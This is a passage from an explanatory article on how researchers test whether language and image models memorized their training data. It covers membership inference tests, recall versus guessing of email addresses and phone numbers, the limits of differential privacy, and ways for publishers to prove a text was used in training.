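likelihood ratio = p(score | trained with the text) ÷ p(score | trained without the text)

Here p is the height of each bell curve at the observed score. A ratio well above 1 is evidence of membership. If the curves are accurate, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test based on the same score finds more members at the same false positive rate. Because the loss does not follow a bell curve closely, Carlini and colleagues use log(q ÷ (1 − q)) as the score for classifiers, where q is the probability the model gives the correct label.

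For the insurer, we assume for simplicity that the loss follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the new customer's letter and 0.1 for the aquarium letter.

| | New customer's letter (non-member) | Aquarium letter (member) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the base model | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Loss under the model being tested | 0.60 | 2.6 |
| Gain over the base model | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Average loss of OUT models | 0.62 | 3.0 |
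| Average loss of IN models | 0.58 | 2.6 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | About 3,000 |

The new customer's letter has a low loss under every model that has learned the insurer's style, so this is no longer evidence that the letter was in the training data. The aquarium letter's loss of 2.6 is typical for the IN models and four standard deviations below the average for the OUT models.

Training IN models is inconvenient because the evaluator has to know in advance which texts to test. A version of LiRA that needs less compute uses only OUT models and calculates how often a model that never trained on the text would do at least as well on it as the model being tested. This would happen about a third of the time for the new customer's letter and about once in 30,000 times for the aquarium letter. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, this version found at most 20 per cent fewer members than the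 full version at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

On the small photographs, the full version identified 8.4 per cent of members at that rate, while the raw loss identified none. The full version did worse on text, identifying only 1.4 per cent of members for a small GPT-2 model trained on sentences from Wikipedia.

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this weakness to averaging the loss over each text. They fine-tuned 64 copies of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations in which people describe themselves. They added each of 10,000 test texts to the training data of a random half of the copies, and tested every copy against the other 63. Their version of LiRA models how the token losses vary together instead of averaging them. If one word of a familiar phrase is easy to predict, the next probably is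 too, so a run of low losses is weaker evidence that the model was trained on the text than the same number of unrelated low losses.

Across these models and a smaller network trained from scratch, this version found up to 87.5 times as many members as standard LiRA at a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. With fewer than 16 reference models, a version that used the average loss was slightly better, but it stopped improving at 32, while the more detailed version kept improving as the researchers added more. A weak result from matched models can therefore mean that the test discarded too much information rather than that the model memorized little.

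Matched models also require matched data. Lu and colleagues object that an attacker rarely has texts resembling a private fine-tuning set. The insurer does have such texts, so LiRA suits a developer checking a model before release much better than it suits an outsider. This is one reason some researchers doubt that such tests can prove what a commercial model was trained on.

### How far strong tests get on pretrained models

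Fine-tuning usually passes several times over a small dataset, whereas pretraining may use each text only once among millions. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured how well LiRA can work under the harder conditions of pretraining. They pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages, and used 128 reference models for each attack. The models made one pass over a dataset of about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio widely used to get the most from a given amount of computing power. The AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was highest for a model with 85 million parameters.

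Repeating the training data made the test more successful. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which is the same number of tokens. In a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Repetition and smaller datasets are thus likely reasons why fine-tuned models leak more.

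Even where LiRA did better than guessing, its classifications of single texts were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts it ranked as most likely to be members for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Half of all candidates were members, so guessing would have found about 500. When the researchers repeated the training with the data in a different order, the classification of many texts could change.

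Correctly identifying a text as training data also did not mean that the model was likely to output it. Of the 713 texts correctly identified, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of producing it.

### When few candidates are members

These experiments used equal numbers of members and non-members. An outsider who wants to know which of a city's residents are in a hospital's training data faces a very different mixture. What matters to this outsider is precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members. It follows from Bayes' rule:

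precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the share of candidates who are members, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose the outsider has 10,000 candidates, of whom 100 are members, and a test that performs as well as Chen and colleagues' did on the Khan Academy lessons. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it flags about 15 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision, the share of flagged people who are in the data, is about 13 per cent. If half of the candidates were members, the same test would flag 730 members and 50 non-members, a precision of 94 per cent.

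| False positive rate | True positive rate | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.8% | 84% | 37% | 5% |
| 1% | 14.6% | 94% | 62% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 2.6% | 96% | 74% | 21% |

A stricter threshold improves precision but misses more members. In the bottom row, where 1 per cent of people are members, the test identifies two or three of the 100 members, and nearly four in five of the people it flags are not members. With the 10 per cent false positive rate that Savine proposes, 95 per cent of the people flagged would not be members.

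By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. If 1 per cent of candidate letters were in the insurer's fine-tuning set, the ratio of 3,000 would raise the probability that the aquarium letter was in the set from 1 to about 97 per cent. The probability for the new customer's letter would stay at 1 per cent. But the figure of 3,000 assumes that the bell curve is accurate four standard deviations from its centre, and a few dozen reference models will almost never produce a score far enough out to check that assumption.

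Jebreel, Sánchez and their co-authors (2026) tested LiRA under less favourable assumptions in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. For each set-up, they trained 256 classifiers of images or purchase records and attacked each in turn. They first trained models on the small photographs as Carlini and colleagues had, then added stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied distortions of the images. In a third set-up, they applied these measures while fine-tuning a network already trained on a large image collection. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, LiRA found 10.3 per cent of members in the original set-up, 2.7 per cent with the stronger measures and 0.5 per cent with the fine-tuned network. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 93.6 to 94.1 and then 97.0 per cent.

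Those detection rates still depend on the attacker setting the threshold using the true membership of the target's own data. A real attacker has to set it on the reference models and hope that it works on the target. In the set-up with stronger measures, a threshold intended to give a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent gave an average of 0.033 per cent, 33 times the intended rate. Average precision was 90.9 per cent when a tenth of the candidates were members and 66.5 per cent when 1 per cent were. For the fine-tuned network, it was 70.8 per cent when a tenth were members.

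These percentages may not hold for language models, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuned language models can leak much more. But any attacker who has no known members to check a threshold against will have difficulty setting one. Jebreel and Sánchez also found that, at the strictest thresholds, repeating the whole procedure often flagged different examples. Ranking the examples by likelihood ratio was more stable, although the very top still changed between runs.

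## Email addresses and phone numbers: recalled or guessed from the prompt

Membership tests check whether a text was in the training data. Many privacy evaluations instead prompt a model for someone's email address or phone number and count the correct answers. A correct email address isn't necessarily recalled, because many addresses are just the owner's name followed by a common provider, and a model can guess those without having seen them.

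Much of the early work used the Enron emails, a public archive of messages from a bankrupt American energy company. In 2022, Huang and colleagues found that exploiting naming conventions made it much easier to recover addresses from this archive. But in 2021, Lehman and colleagues largely failed to find sensitive data in BERT, an early language model, using simple techniques after training it on clinical notes, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues report in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025).

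### Scoring what the prompt gives away

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, propose to count a correct answer as evidence of memorization only if the prompt contained little of it. They call this cue-resistant memorization. Their cue score is:

c(s, p) = length of the longest unbroken string that s and p share ÷ length of s

Here s is the target and p is the prompt, both in lower case and without spaces or punctuation. For an email address, the researchers score the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, ignoring endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, they compare only digits.

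Suppose the prompt is "The email of Odalind Quarrelby is" and the answer is odalind.quarrelby@gmail.com (an invented person and address). All 16 letters of the name are in the prompt. So are four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The cue score is (16 + 4) ÷ 21, or 0.95. Other addresses for the same person would score lower:

| Address | Shared before the @ | Shared in the domain | Cue score |
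|---|---|---|---|
| odalind.quarrelby@gmail.com | 16 of 16 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 |
| oquarrelby47@fjordpost.example | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 0.48 |
| kayakfan83@fjordpost.example | 1 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 0.11 |

The researchers then calculate the hit rate on low-cue prompts alone:

HR(τ) = share of exact answers among prompts with c(s, p) < τ

With τ at 0.5, the first address no longer counts, even if the model gets it right. Tiwari and colleagues' prior-aware ratio would not filter it out, because the address is likely only after its owner's name and so looks specific to that prompt.

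### Three models and 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a collection of web pages. Because mC4 is public, they could check what the models had seen. They collected passages in 32 languages that contained a name, an email address and a phone number. In the main test, they gave each model the 100 tokens that preceded the address or number in the training data.

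| Model size (parameters) | Email hits | Average cue score, hits and misses | Phone hits | Average cue score, hits and misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 and 0.50 | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 and 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 0.89 and 0.50 | 91 (0.19%) | 0.84 and 0.18 |
| 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 0.90 and 0.50 | 17 (0.03%) | 0.89 and 0.18 |

The hit rate was close to zero in every language for prompts with a cue score below 0.5. In many of the phone hits, the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number that differed from the phone number by one or two digits. Half of the largest model's phone hits came from French pages, which contained many such near-duplicate numbers.

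A second test gave the models only a name, or a name and one of the two contact details. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses, 143 of them Gmail, for a hit rate of 0.06 per cent. The few correct phone numbers were all in Russian, and each one's digits appeared in the email address in the prompt. When the researchers replaced the prompts in each language with English ones, the number of correct email addresses rose to 307, mostly because of additional Gmail addresses. They suspect that the "mail" in "email" made the model more likely to produce Gmail addresses. Changing the prompt cannot change what a model has memorized, so a raw count of hits is a poor measure of memorization.

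The best evidence for guessing comes from a comparison with 16,826 items that the models had never trained on. At each level of cue, the models got these right about as often as the training items. This comparison is closer to a counterfactual baseline than the cue score is, because it estimates how often the models would succeed without having seen the item. The models may still have memorized some items. If about 1 per cent of answers are correct in both groups, a difference of nearly 0.2 percentage points, or about one correct email answer in six, could go undetected in samples of this size.

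Luo and colleagues also ran eight membership tests on passages containing email addresses. The AUCs were mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, close to random guessing. But the reference models came from a different family, BLOOM, and none of the tests used matched models, so the tests may have missed some memorization.

### Where the cue score can mislead

The cue score can discard real recall. A model might have memorized Odalind Quarrelby's Gmail address from a web page and, without having seen that page, might have guessed a different provider. The rule excludes that hit because the address was guessable, even though the model recalled it. The comparison with unseen items avoids this problem for the group as a whole, but it can't show whether the model recalled or guessed a particular address.

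A low score doesn't prove recall either. One email hit on a Belarusian page had a cue score of zero, but the score compares characters without converting between alphabets, so the model could still have guessed the address from a name in Cyrillic. A phone number hit on an English page is a better candidate for recall, because the prompt shared only a fifth of the number's digits.

Another test used a prompt with no cues, which simply asked for a list of phone numbers. The largest model produced 2,074 real ones, about 0.3 per cent of its output. Luo and colleagues consider this kind of leakage negligible, and none of these numbers matched the hits in the other tests. Even without cues, the model might have produced them by coincidence, because phone numbers follow national formats and many possible numbers are in use. To estimate how often this happens, an evaluator could count how often the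 model's output matches real numbers that were absent from its training data.

The three models are small and old by current standards, and none was fine-tuned on private data. When Luo and colleagues repeated the main test on the Enron emails with GPT-J, the average cue score was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Cues still mattered, but the gap was smaller than in the multilingual models.

Larger models provide clearer evidence of recall. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) covers three models with 8 to 671 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no personal data made Enron email addresses easier to extract, but the models never produced any of the decoy addresses, which they had not seen. If the decoys were as easy to guess as the real addresses, guessing cannot explain the increase. The evidence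 covers only English Enron addresses.

### Subtracting the base model's guesses

Fine-tuning on private data allows a more direct comparison, because the base model cannot have seen the data. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on them. They then gave the base and fine-tuned models a person's name and checked whether the correct detail was among the top 50 guesses.

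| Detail | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, medical data | 7.88% | 15.85% | 7.97 |
| City, medical data | 11.08% | 15.74% | 4.66 |
| City, legal data | About 30% | About 36% | About 6 |

Without the base model as a comparison, the legal data would seem to leak cities more than twice as badly as the medical data. Most of that gap existed before fine-tuning, because people in the legal data were concentrated in fewer, more predictable cities. The researchers had already excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the base model guessed for almost everyone. Dates of birth are much harder to guess, and even the fine-tuned model found only 0.19 per cent of them in the medical data.

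Fine-tuning also raised the share of email addresses found by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, from 5.45 to 13.18 per cent. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the increase grew with model size.

Furukawa and Oprea attribute the difference to personal details learned in fine-tuning. But as with the insurer's house style, some of it may come from patterns in the other records, such as how the invented addresses were formed or which cities were common. When the prompt also imitated the format of the training conversations, without adding any facts about the person, the gain for cities rose from 4.66 to 14.72 points. That is about as much as the model gained from the person's whole record with the private details removed. The familiar format may have helped the model recall the right city, or it may have made the model favour cities that were common in the data. Testing the model on invented people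 left out of the training data would help to distinguish the two.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the number of correct guesses. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested models fine-tuned on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The researchers gave each model the text that preceded a name and counted how often it produced any name from the summaries. A base model with one billion parameters did so 1,940 times, although the summaries had never left the hospital. Five fine-tuned versions, which differed only in the random choices made in training, did so between 376 and 2,925 times. Testing only one fine-tuned model could therefore have suggested either a large leak or a large improvement in privacy.

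One of these models also produced far fewer correct postcodes than the base model, 30 instead of 775. The researchers think this is because base models guess common values, and fine-tuning on clinical text suppresses some of these guesses. Yet the fine-tuned model gave the true names in the summaries higher probabilities than the base model did. A fall in the total can hide new memorization, because lost guesses offset newly learned names. Comparing the two models name by name would reveal this.

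Some studies report no baseline for their extraction results. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on reports of cyberattacks and recovered 19.23 per cent of the port numbers and 13.64 per cent of the email addresses in one dataset. The researchers suggest that repetition in the training data is the likely cause of the higher figure for ports. But port numbers identify services on a computer, and some, such as port 80 for web traffic, are very common. The base model may have guessed many of the same ports, but without its score we can't tell how many.

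### When one person's data exposes another's

Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on that text. They first checked that the base model produced none of the addresses for the same prompts. Fine-tuning was therefore necessary for the leaks, but the model could still have assembled some addresses from patterns it had learned from other addresses.

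A model fine-tuned on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, and one fine-tuned on all of them revealed 283. Having more addresses to find explains only part of this increase. The first tenth of the addresses were in every model's training data, and the number of these that leaked rose more than sevenfold as the researchers added others.

The researchers deleted every address that the model had revealed and fine-tuned the base model again on the remaining data. Somewhat unexpectedly, the new model revealed addresses that the old one had not, and the same prompts produced none only after four rounds of deletion and retraining. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers trained five more models without removing anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more distinct addresses.

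Some email addresses leaked only after later training on similar text. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they repeated the later training without any text containing the names in those addresses, all but 10 stopped leaking. Whether a model reveals an address can therefore depend on both the address and other people's data, which makes it hard to label a leak as purely recalled or purely guessed.

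### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy turns the comparison with and without a record into a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of possible outcomes O:

P(A(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in O) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less one record can change the result. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each record's influence on training and adding random noise. The inequality also limits membership tests. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, a test with a 1 per cent false positive rate can identify at most 2.7 per cent of members.

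In the invented clinic, the model trained without the patient's record gave the right diagnosis 29 per cent of the time. With ε at 0.1 and a negligible δ, adding the record could raise this to at most 32 per cent. The guarantee does not limit the original 29 per cent, which came from general text and other patients' records.

In a test by Szep and colleagues on a smaller set of pathology reports, the base model produced 265 pieces of personal information that matched the data. The count fell to 130 after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 269 after fine-tuning with differential privacy. The researchers suggest that the added noise made the model less coherent. The noise may also have kept the model from learning much from the reports, including the clinical style that suppresses guesses, which would explain why 269 is close to the base model's figure.

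The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Szep and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects the person who contributed a record, but not necessarily the people it describes. If five records contain the same phone number, the limit for all five is e^(5ε), or about 148 when ε is 1. They used an ε of 6 in most of their experiments, which allows a factor of about 400 even for a single record. Any protection they observed at that setting is mostly an experimental finding rather than a mathematical guarantee.

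### Whether a correct guess is a privacy harm

The US Census Bureau's decision to use differential privacy for the 2020 census led to a public dispute over this question. Kenny and colleagues predicted voters' ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods as accurately with the protected data as with the earlier census data. They concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that this was how the system was meant to work. They gave the example of Mr S., a 40-year-old smoker. Medical research shows that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. If this inference violated his privacy, science would be a privacy attack. The research was done before he was born, so he could not have prevented the inference by withholding his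 data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to definitions that compare what is known about a person before and after a data release, because they count any general knowledge gained as a violation.

Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, object that this answer is built into the definition of differential privacy, which assumes that learning about one person from other people's records is harmless. An accurate inference can still disclose something private, and the job applicant in the clinic example could be turned down because of one.

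Language models make this objection more pressing because they can draw such inferences cheaply from ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found that models could infer personal attributes from text the user supplied, at a scale not previously possible. Anonymizing the text did not reliably prevent these inferences. They argue that privacy research should look beyond memorized training data.

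A further argument from Bun and colleagues applies less well to inferences from a person's own posts or messages. They point out that a prediction of ethnicity from name and neighbourhood changes if the person moves across the country, so it concerns a statistical relationship and not the individual. Posts and messages still describe the person after they move, so an inference from them combines a general pattern with evidence about one individual.

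Assistants that remember earlier conversations pose a related problem. *InferPriv* (2026) tests whether an assistant's replies allow someone to infer sensitive facts about a user. When assistants were instructed to protect privacy, the inference rate was 20.6 per cent if the stored records never named the sensitive fact and 21.0 per cent if most of them did. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), AI agents linked details from separate sessions and disclosed private facts that no single record stated. Differential privacy during training would not prevent either disclosure, because the evidence is in the user's stored data.

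A defender of differential privacy can accept that these disclosures are harmful and still reject the broader definition. The guarantee covers the risk people take by contributing a record to a training set. Other rules have to limit what an assistant may infer, or what an employer may do with the answer. This division is reasonable, but it means a hospital can't cite differential privacy as evidence that its model will reveal nothing sensitive about its patients.

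How much an inference reveals also depends on its accuracy and on what people could have worked out without the model. The largest model in Luo and colleagues' study produced the right email address in about 6 of every 10,000 attempts when given little more than a name. A user could not tell which six were right, and anyone who knew the name could have tried the obvious Gmail address without a model.

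## Proving that a text was in the training data

Most of the researchers in the previous sections knew what their models had trained on or could compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. A newspaper that suspects a company of training a commercial model on its articles has neither advantage, and it also has to convince a judge. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) call the evidence the newspaper needs a training-data proof. They argue that membership inference cannot provide one for a large commercial model, however good the tests become, and they describe other methods that can.

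### Why a proof needs a false positive rate

Suppose a newspaper shows that a model has a very low loss on one of the newspaper's articles. This is evidence of training on the article only if the loss would probably have been higher without that training. The newspaper therefore has to show that its test has a low false positive rate, meaning that the test would rarely give a positive result when the developer had not used the article.

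That rate depends on how the model would have behaved without the article. Statisticians call the assumption that a test tries to refute the null hypothesis, and here it is that the model trained without the article. To make this precise, Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that the developer collected a dataset D containing the article x, then tossed a coin to decide whether to remove x before training. The false positive rate is:

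FPR = P(the test says the model trained on x, given that it trained on D without x)

The article stays fixed, and the probability is over the random choices made in training. One could estimate it by training many models on D without x and counting how often the test flags x. Researchers can do this with small models of their own, as LiRA does with its OUT models.

Nobody outside the company can estimate this rate for a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what else D contains or exactly how the company trained the model. Even if they knew both, each trial would require training another very large model. As long as nobody can estimate the rate, the developer can reply that the low loss might have occurred even without the text in the training data.

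The argument applies only to proof by outsiders, since a hospital that trains its own models can train the comparison models too.

### Substitutes for retraining

The most common substitute is a set of texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after the developer collected its data. The newspaper runs its test on these and reports how often the test wrongly flags one. But this measures errors across many texts for one model, whereas the false positive rate is how often the test would wrongly flag the same text across many models.

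Zhang, Das and colleagues show the difference with an extreme example. In it, half of all models trained without the article x give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while every model gives every other unseen text a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time. It would never flag the later articles, so the newspaper would report a false positive rate of zero. The developer may have trained a model that happens to give this one article a low loss, and testing more of the other articles would not reveal that.

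Later articles also mention new events and people, which makes them harder to predict. An older article can therefore have a lower loss than all of them even if the model never trained on it.

To reduce this problem, some researchers choose texts from just before and just after the date when data collection ended. An earlier paper by Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers posted in the month before and the month after the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model. Simple classifiers could not distinguish the two groups. However, the test then covers only one month of publications. A developer with a cutoff in February may also have copied the website a year earlier, in which case none of the tested texts would be in the training data, even if thousands of older ones were. Training data can also be newer than the official cutoff, as OpenAI has acknowledged about some of its own.

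In 2024, Maini and colleagues suggested that an author could compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, which seems to avoid the problem of dates. If each version was equally likely to be published, a much lower loss on the published one would suggest that the model had trained on it. But final versions are usually more polished than drafts, so a model might predict them better even without having trained on them.

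Zhang, Das and colleagues think a more serious objection is that publishing a text changes other texts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the text with Harry Potter's name than to the same text with Leo Osborne's, because it trained on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that it had trained on the books.

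A fair comparison would require a model trained on the internet of a world in which Rowling had published "Leo Osborne" and every review and fan site matched. The same objection weakens a piece of evidence in a lawsuit where authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, because a model could learn to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

### The reply from dataset inference

Maini and colleagues propose a form of dataset inference that combines the weak membership signals from hundreds of suspect texts and compares them with those from a set the model was not trained on. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect texts. It is valid only if the two sets would produce similar signals in a model trained on neither.

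In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), who include two of the researchers behind the original method, accept that this condition is hard to meet. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not trained on, using other unseen posts by the same blogger as the comparison set. The test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the first set, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own topic and vocabulary, so the two sets differed slightly, and this was enough to mislead the test.

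The researchers generate the comparison set. They cut an author's texts into short snippets and fine-tune a language model on some of them. That model then writes new endings for the remaining snippets, and the test compares the real endings with the generated ones. Because generated text differs slightly from real text, the researchers train two classifiers to tell them apart. One sees only the text, and the other also sees the membership signals from the model under test. If the second classifier does better, the improvement should come from the model under test having been trained on the real endings.

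This gave the right answer on the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. With a threshold of 0.05, it was also right for all 16 collections of text tested from the Pile, Pythia's training data. But for 4 of the 16 sets that the model had not trained on, the p-value was between 0.06 and 0.09, so the original method's looser threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly identified all four as training data.

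Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that membership tests tend to classify machine-written text as training data, even when a different model wrote it. A generated comparison set could therefore look as much like training data as the texts the model did train on, which would hide the evidence that it trained on them. The second classifier is meant to correct for differences between generated and human-written text, but it needs a generator whose text closely resembles the author's.

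Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both versions on models whose training data is known. With 2,000 documents per set and a properly matched comparison set, the original method was right in 28 of 32 cases. The version with generated text was right in 12, because 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. With the generators that Zhao and colleagues had trained on nearly all of each collection, it was right in 23.

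The original method did worse on OLMo 2, an open model, when the researchers compared the training and test questions of standard benchmarks. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of the model had been trained on the training questions of two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, possibly because those questions differ from the test questions in difficulty or style. Across all 335 evaluations, which also covered a third method, 201 results were correct. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a transparent record of the training data is still better evidence than any of these tests.

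Better comparison sets do not resolve the Harry Potter objection. If other websites quote or discuss a published text, its real endings will be more familiar to the model than generated ones, whether or not the developer trained on the original. The two classifiers would register that familiarity as a sign of such training.

### Ranking a random identifier

A publisher who prepares in advance can avoid these problems. Before publishing an article, it adds a string drawn at random from a known set of possibilities, for instance in a part of the web page that readers don't see. Researchers call such a string a canary. After the model's release, the publisher measures the model's loss on the real string and on all the strings it might have drawn instead, and ranks them from lowest loss to highest. If the real one is among the first k, the publisher concludes that the model trained on it. The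 false positive rate then has a simple limit:

FPR ≤ k ÷ N

Here N is the number of possible strings. In the ranking from any model that did not train on the string, at most k strings can occupy the first k places. The publisher drew its string at random, independently of the model, so the chance that the string is one of those k is at most k ÷ N. This bound holds for every such model, so nobody has to train one for comparison.

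Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest a nine-digit number, which gives a billion possibilities.

| The publisher claims a match if the real number ranks | k | Highest possible false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| In the first thousand | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| In the first 10 million | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

The publisher has to choose k before looking at the result. It can score 9,999 randomly drawn alternatives instead of a billion numbers. If the real number has a lower loss than all of them, the chance of this happening without training is 1 in 10,000.

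Many weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a newspaper gives each of 500 articles its own random number and uses the 1 in 100 rule. If the model had not been trained on the articles, about 5 numbers would pass by chance, and the probability of 20 or more passing would be below one in a million. Twenty passes could therefore be convincing evidence even if the model had barely learned any single number. Dataset inference also combines weak signals, but here the publisher's random draws guarantee a fair comparison.

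The model that behaves oddly on one text is no longer a problem, because the publisher is very unlikely to have drawn the one number that triggers the odd behavior. Publishing the number also has little effect on other texts, since nobody reviews or discusses a meaningless hidden number. But the number must not appear in other sources. If another website copies the whole page, including the hidden parts, a developer could train on the copy without visiting the newspaper's site. A high rank would still show that the number was in the training data, but not where the developer found it.

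A chatbot that searches the web could also read the number from the page while answering, so the publisher would have to test the model without web access to prove that the page was in its training data. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes a test that relies on such web access, using unique strings placed on websites to find out which scrapers supply content to which chatbots. The paper points out that an accidental match becomes less likely as the number of possible strings grows, as in the formula above.

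The limit applies only to false accusations. The test can still miss a text that was used, because a model may learn nothing from a number that appears only once in its training data, and a developer may strip hidden text from web pages before training. The newspaper also needs the model's probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. The method does not work for anything published before the publisher started adding numbers, which includes most of the texts now in dispute.

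Zhang, Das and colleagues also accept watermarking, which spreads a random signal through the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into two lists, then prepares a text that uses more words from one list than usual. A model trained on enough of this text starts to produce words from that list more often, and a statistical test can detect the change. According to a study they cite, this works when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. Even 5 per cent would be far more than one newspaper contributes to a commercial model's training text.

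### Whether long verbatim output needs a control

The remaining method requires no preparation, which makes it the most relevant to existing lawsuits. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that if a model outputs a long passage word for word, the owner doesn't have to estimate what it would have done without that passage. They offer a rough formula:

FPR ≲ number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

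Suppose five tokens are plausible at each point in a passage. A 25-token continuation could then take about 3 × 10¹⁷ forms. If the owner tried 1,000 prompts, the chance of an accidental match would be about 3 in 10¹⁵. The formula also explains why the usual advice is to look for long, unusual passages and to use short prompts that do not contain the answer.

It assumes, however, that all plausible continuations are about equally likely. This is false for "1, 2, 3, 4", as the researchers acknowledge, and it can be false for ordinary prose. A model that always chooses the most likely next token will produce a stock paragraph in full every time, even if many others would have made sense. The owner therefore still needs to know how predictable the passage is to a model that did not train on it.

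Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how much predictability contributes to apparent extraction. They gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 from entries written after its cutoff. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5 per cent of the training passages and 1.8 per cent of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could be due to predictability alone. When they asked for the next 50, it reproduced 37 training passages and one new one, whose text turned out to have been in the training data.

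This comparison uses later texts, a substitute that Zhang, Das and colleagues reject. Cooper and colleagues accept that their guarantee depends on how well the two groups match. But differences between older and newer Wikipedia entries would have to be very large to explain 37 matches against one. The result supports the claim for long passages and shows that it fails for short ones.

The number of prompts tried matters as well. One published method searches for any prompt that is shorter than the target text and makes a model produce it. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 to output a famous remark by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model to output a remark of similar length by the basketball player Jalen Brunson, made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The search tries so many prompts that success is not evidence that the text was in the training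 data.

Researchers often test whether a model trained on a mathematics benchmark by giving it the start of a problem and asking for the rest. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, tried this with seven models on 60 problems from recent American school competitions, most of which the models could not have seen. No model completed any problem exactly when given 40 or 60 per cent of it. When given 80 per cent, the models did so in 8.6 per cent of cases overall, and in 6.2 per cent of cases on the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven models. Many of these problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which was all the models had left to complete.

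Anand also compared each model with models from other families on the same problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, an older benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model roughly reproduced the endings of 22.6 per cent of the problems. The figure fell to 11.4 per cent after Anand excluded problems whose endings the other families could also roughly reproduce. The same filter removed most of the other models' matches. It excludes endings that any model could guess, but it would also exclude problems that all the developers had trained on.

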